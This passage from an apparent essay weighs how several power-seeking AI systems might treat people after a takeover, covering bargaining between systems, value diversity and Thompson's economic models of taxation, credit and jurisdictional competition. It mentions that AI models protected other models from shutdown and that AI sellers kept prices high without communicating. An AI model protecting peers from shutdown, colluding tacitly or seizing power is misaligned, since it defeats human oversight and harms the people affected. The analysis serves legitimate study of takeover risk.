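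*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that groups of powerful agents often settle into arrangements in which no side subjugates or destroys another. This is a useful correction to the idea that conflict must end in conquest. However, the argument concerns agents that all have power over one another, and the worry is that people will no longer have power over AI systems.

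### Systems that value people or need them

The best reply is that some of the AI systems may care what happens to people. Suppose three equally strong systems are about to divide everything within their reach, and one of them wants people to keep the Earth. For systems that can use the resources of other planets and stars, the Earth is a tiny part of the total. The other two would lose very little by agreeing, and much more by fighting. The skill at making deals that worries Yudkowsky would then help people, because one of the systems making the deal would represent their interests.

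Variety in values makes it more likely that at least one system cares about people. If each of three systems has a 30% chance of caring, independently of the others, there is a 66% chance that at least one does. With three copies of one model, the chance is 30%. But three different systems are also more likely to include at least one that would harm people, so variety helps only if the caring system can restrain the others or bargain with them.

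It might be able to do neither, because the other two systems together are twice as strong. They could also threaten people to extract concessions from it, a danger that would not exist if no system in the balance cared about people. And a system might value people in a way that people would hate, for example by keeping them safe but allowing them no choices. There is at least faint evidence that AI systems' concern can extend to humans, since the models that protected other models from shutdown did about as much for an employee facing dismissal.

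Systems that don't care about people might still need them. Thompson (2025) uses a simple model in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* to argue that a selfish superintelligence would refrain from taking everything "under surprisingly weak conditions". Part of the reasoning is an old idea about why rulers tax their subjects instead of robbing them. Suppose people own things worth 100 and produce goods worth 10 a year. A system that takes everything gets 100 once, while one that takes 40% of each year's output gets 4 a year indefinitely. If the system discounts the future by 2% a year, the tax is worth 200 to it, so it leaves people alive and working. At 5%, the tax is worth only 80, so the system gains more by taking everything.

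Thompson also uses the example of trade on credit. A weak producer can protect itself by keeping no stock worth stealing and making goods only after a stronger buyer has paid. If the buyer attacks, it finds nothing to take and loses the goods it has paid for.

Both ideas depend on people making something that the system wants and can't get more easily by itself. Not taking everything is also a low standard, because a ruler who wants the most revenue may still leave subjects very little.

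The third idea Thompson uses, competition between jurisdictions, is the one that needs several AI systems. If people could move between territories run by rival systems, each system would have to offer them somewhat better terms than its rivals or lose what they produce. People would benefit from this balance, but only while their work was worth competing for and the systems did not settle on the same bad terms everywhere. The systems might do that even without communicating, since the AI sellers often kept their prices high without exchanging any messages.
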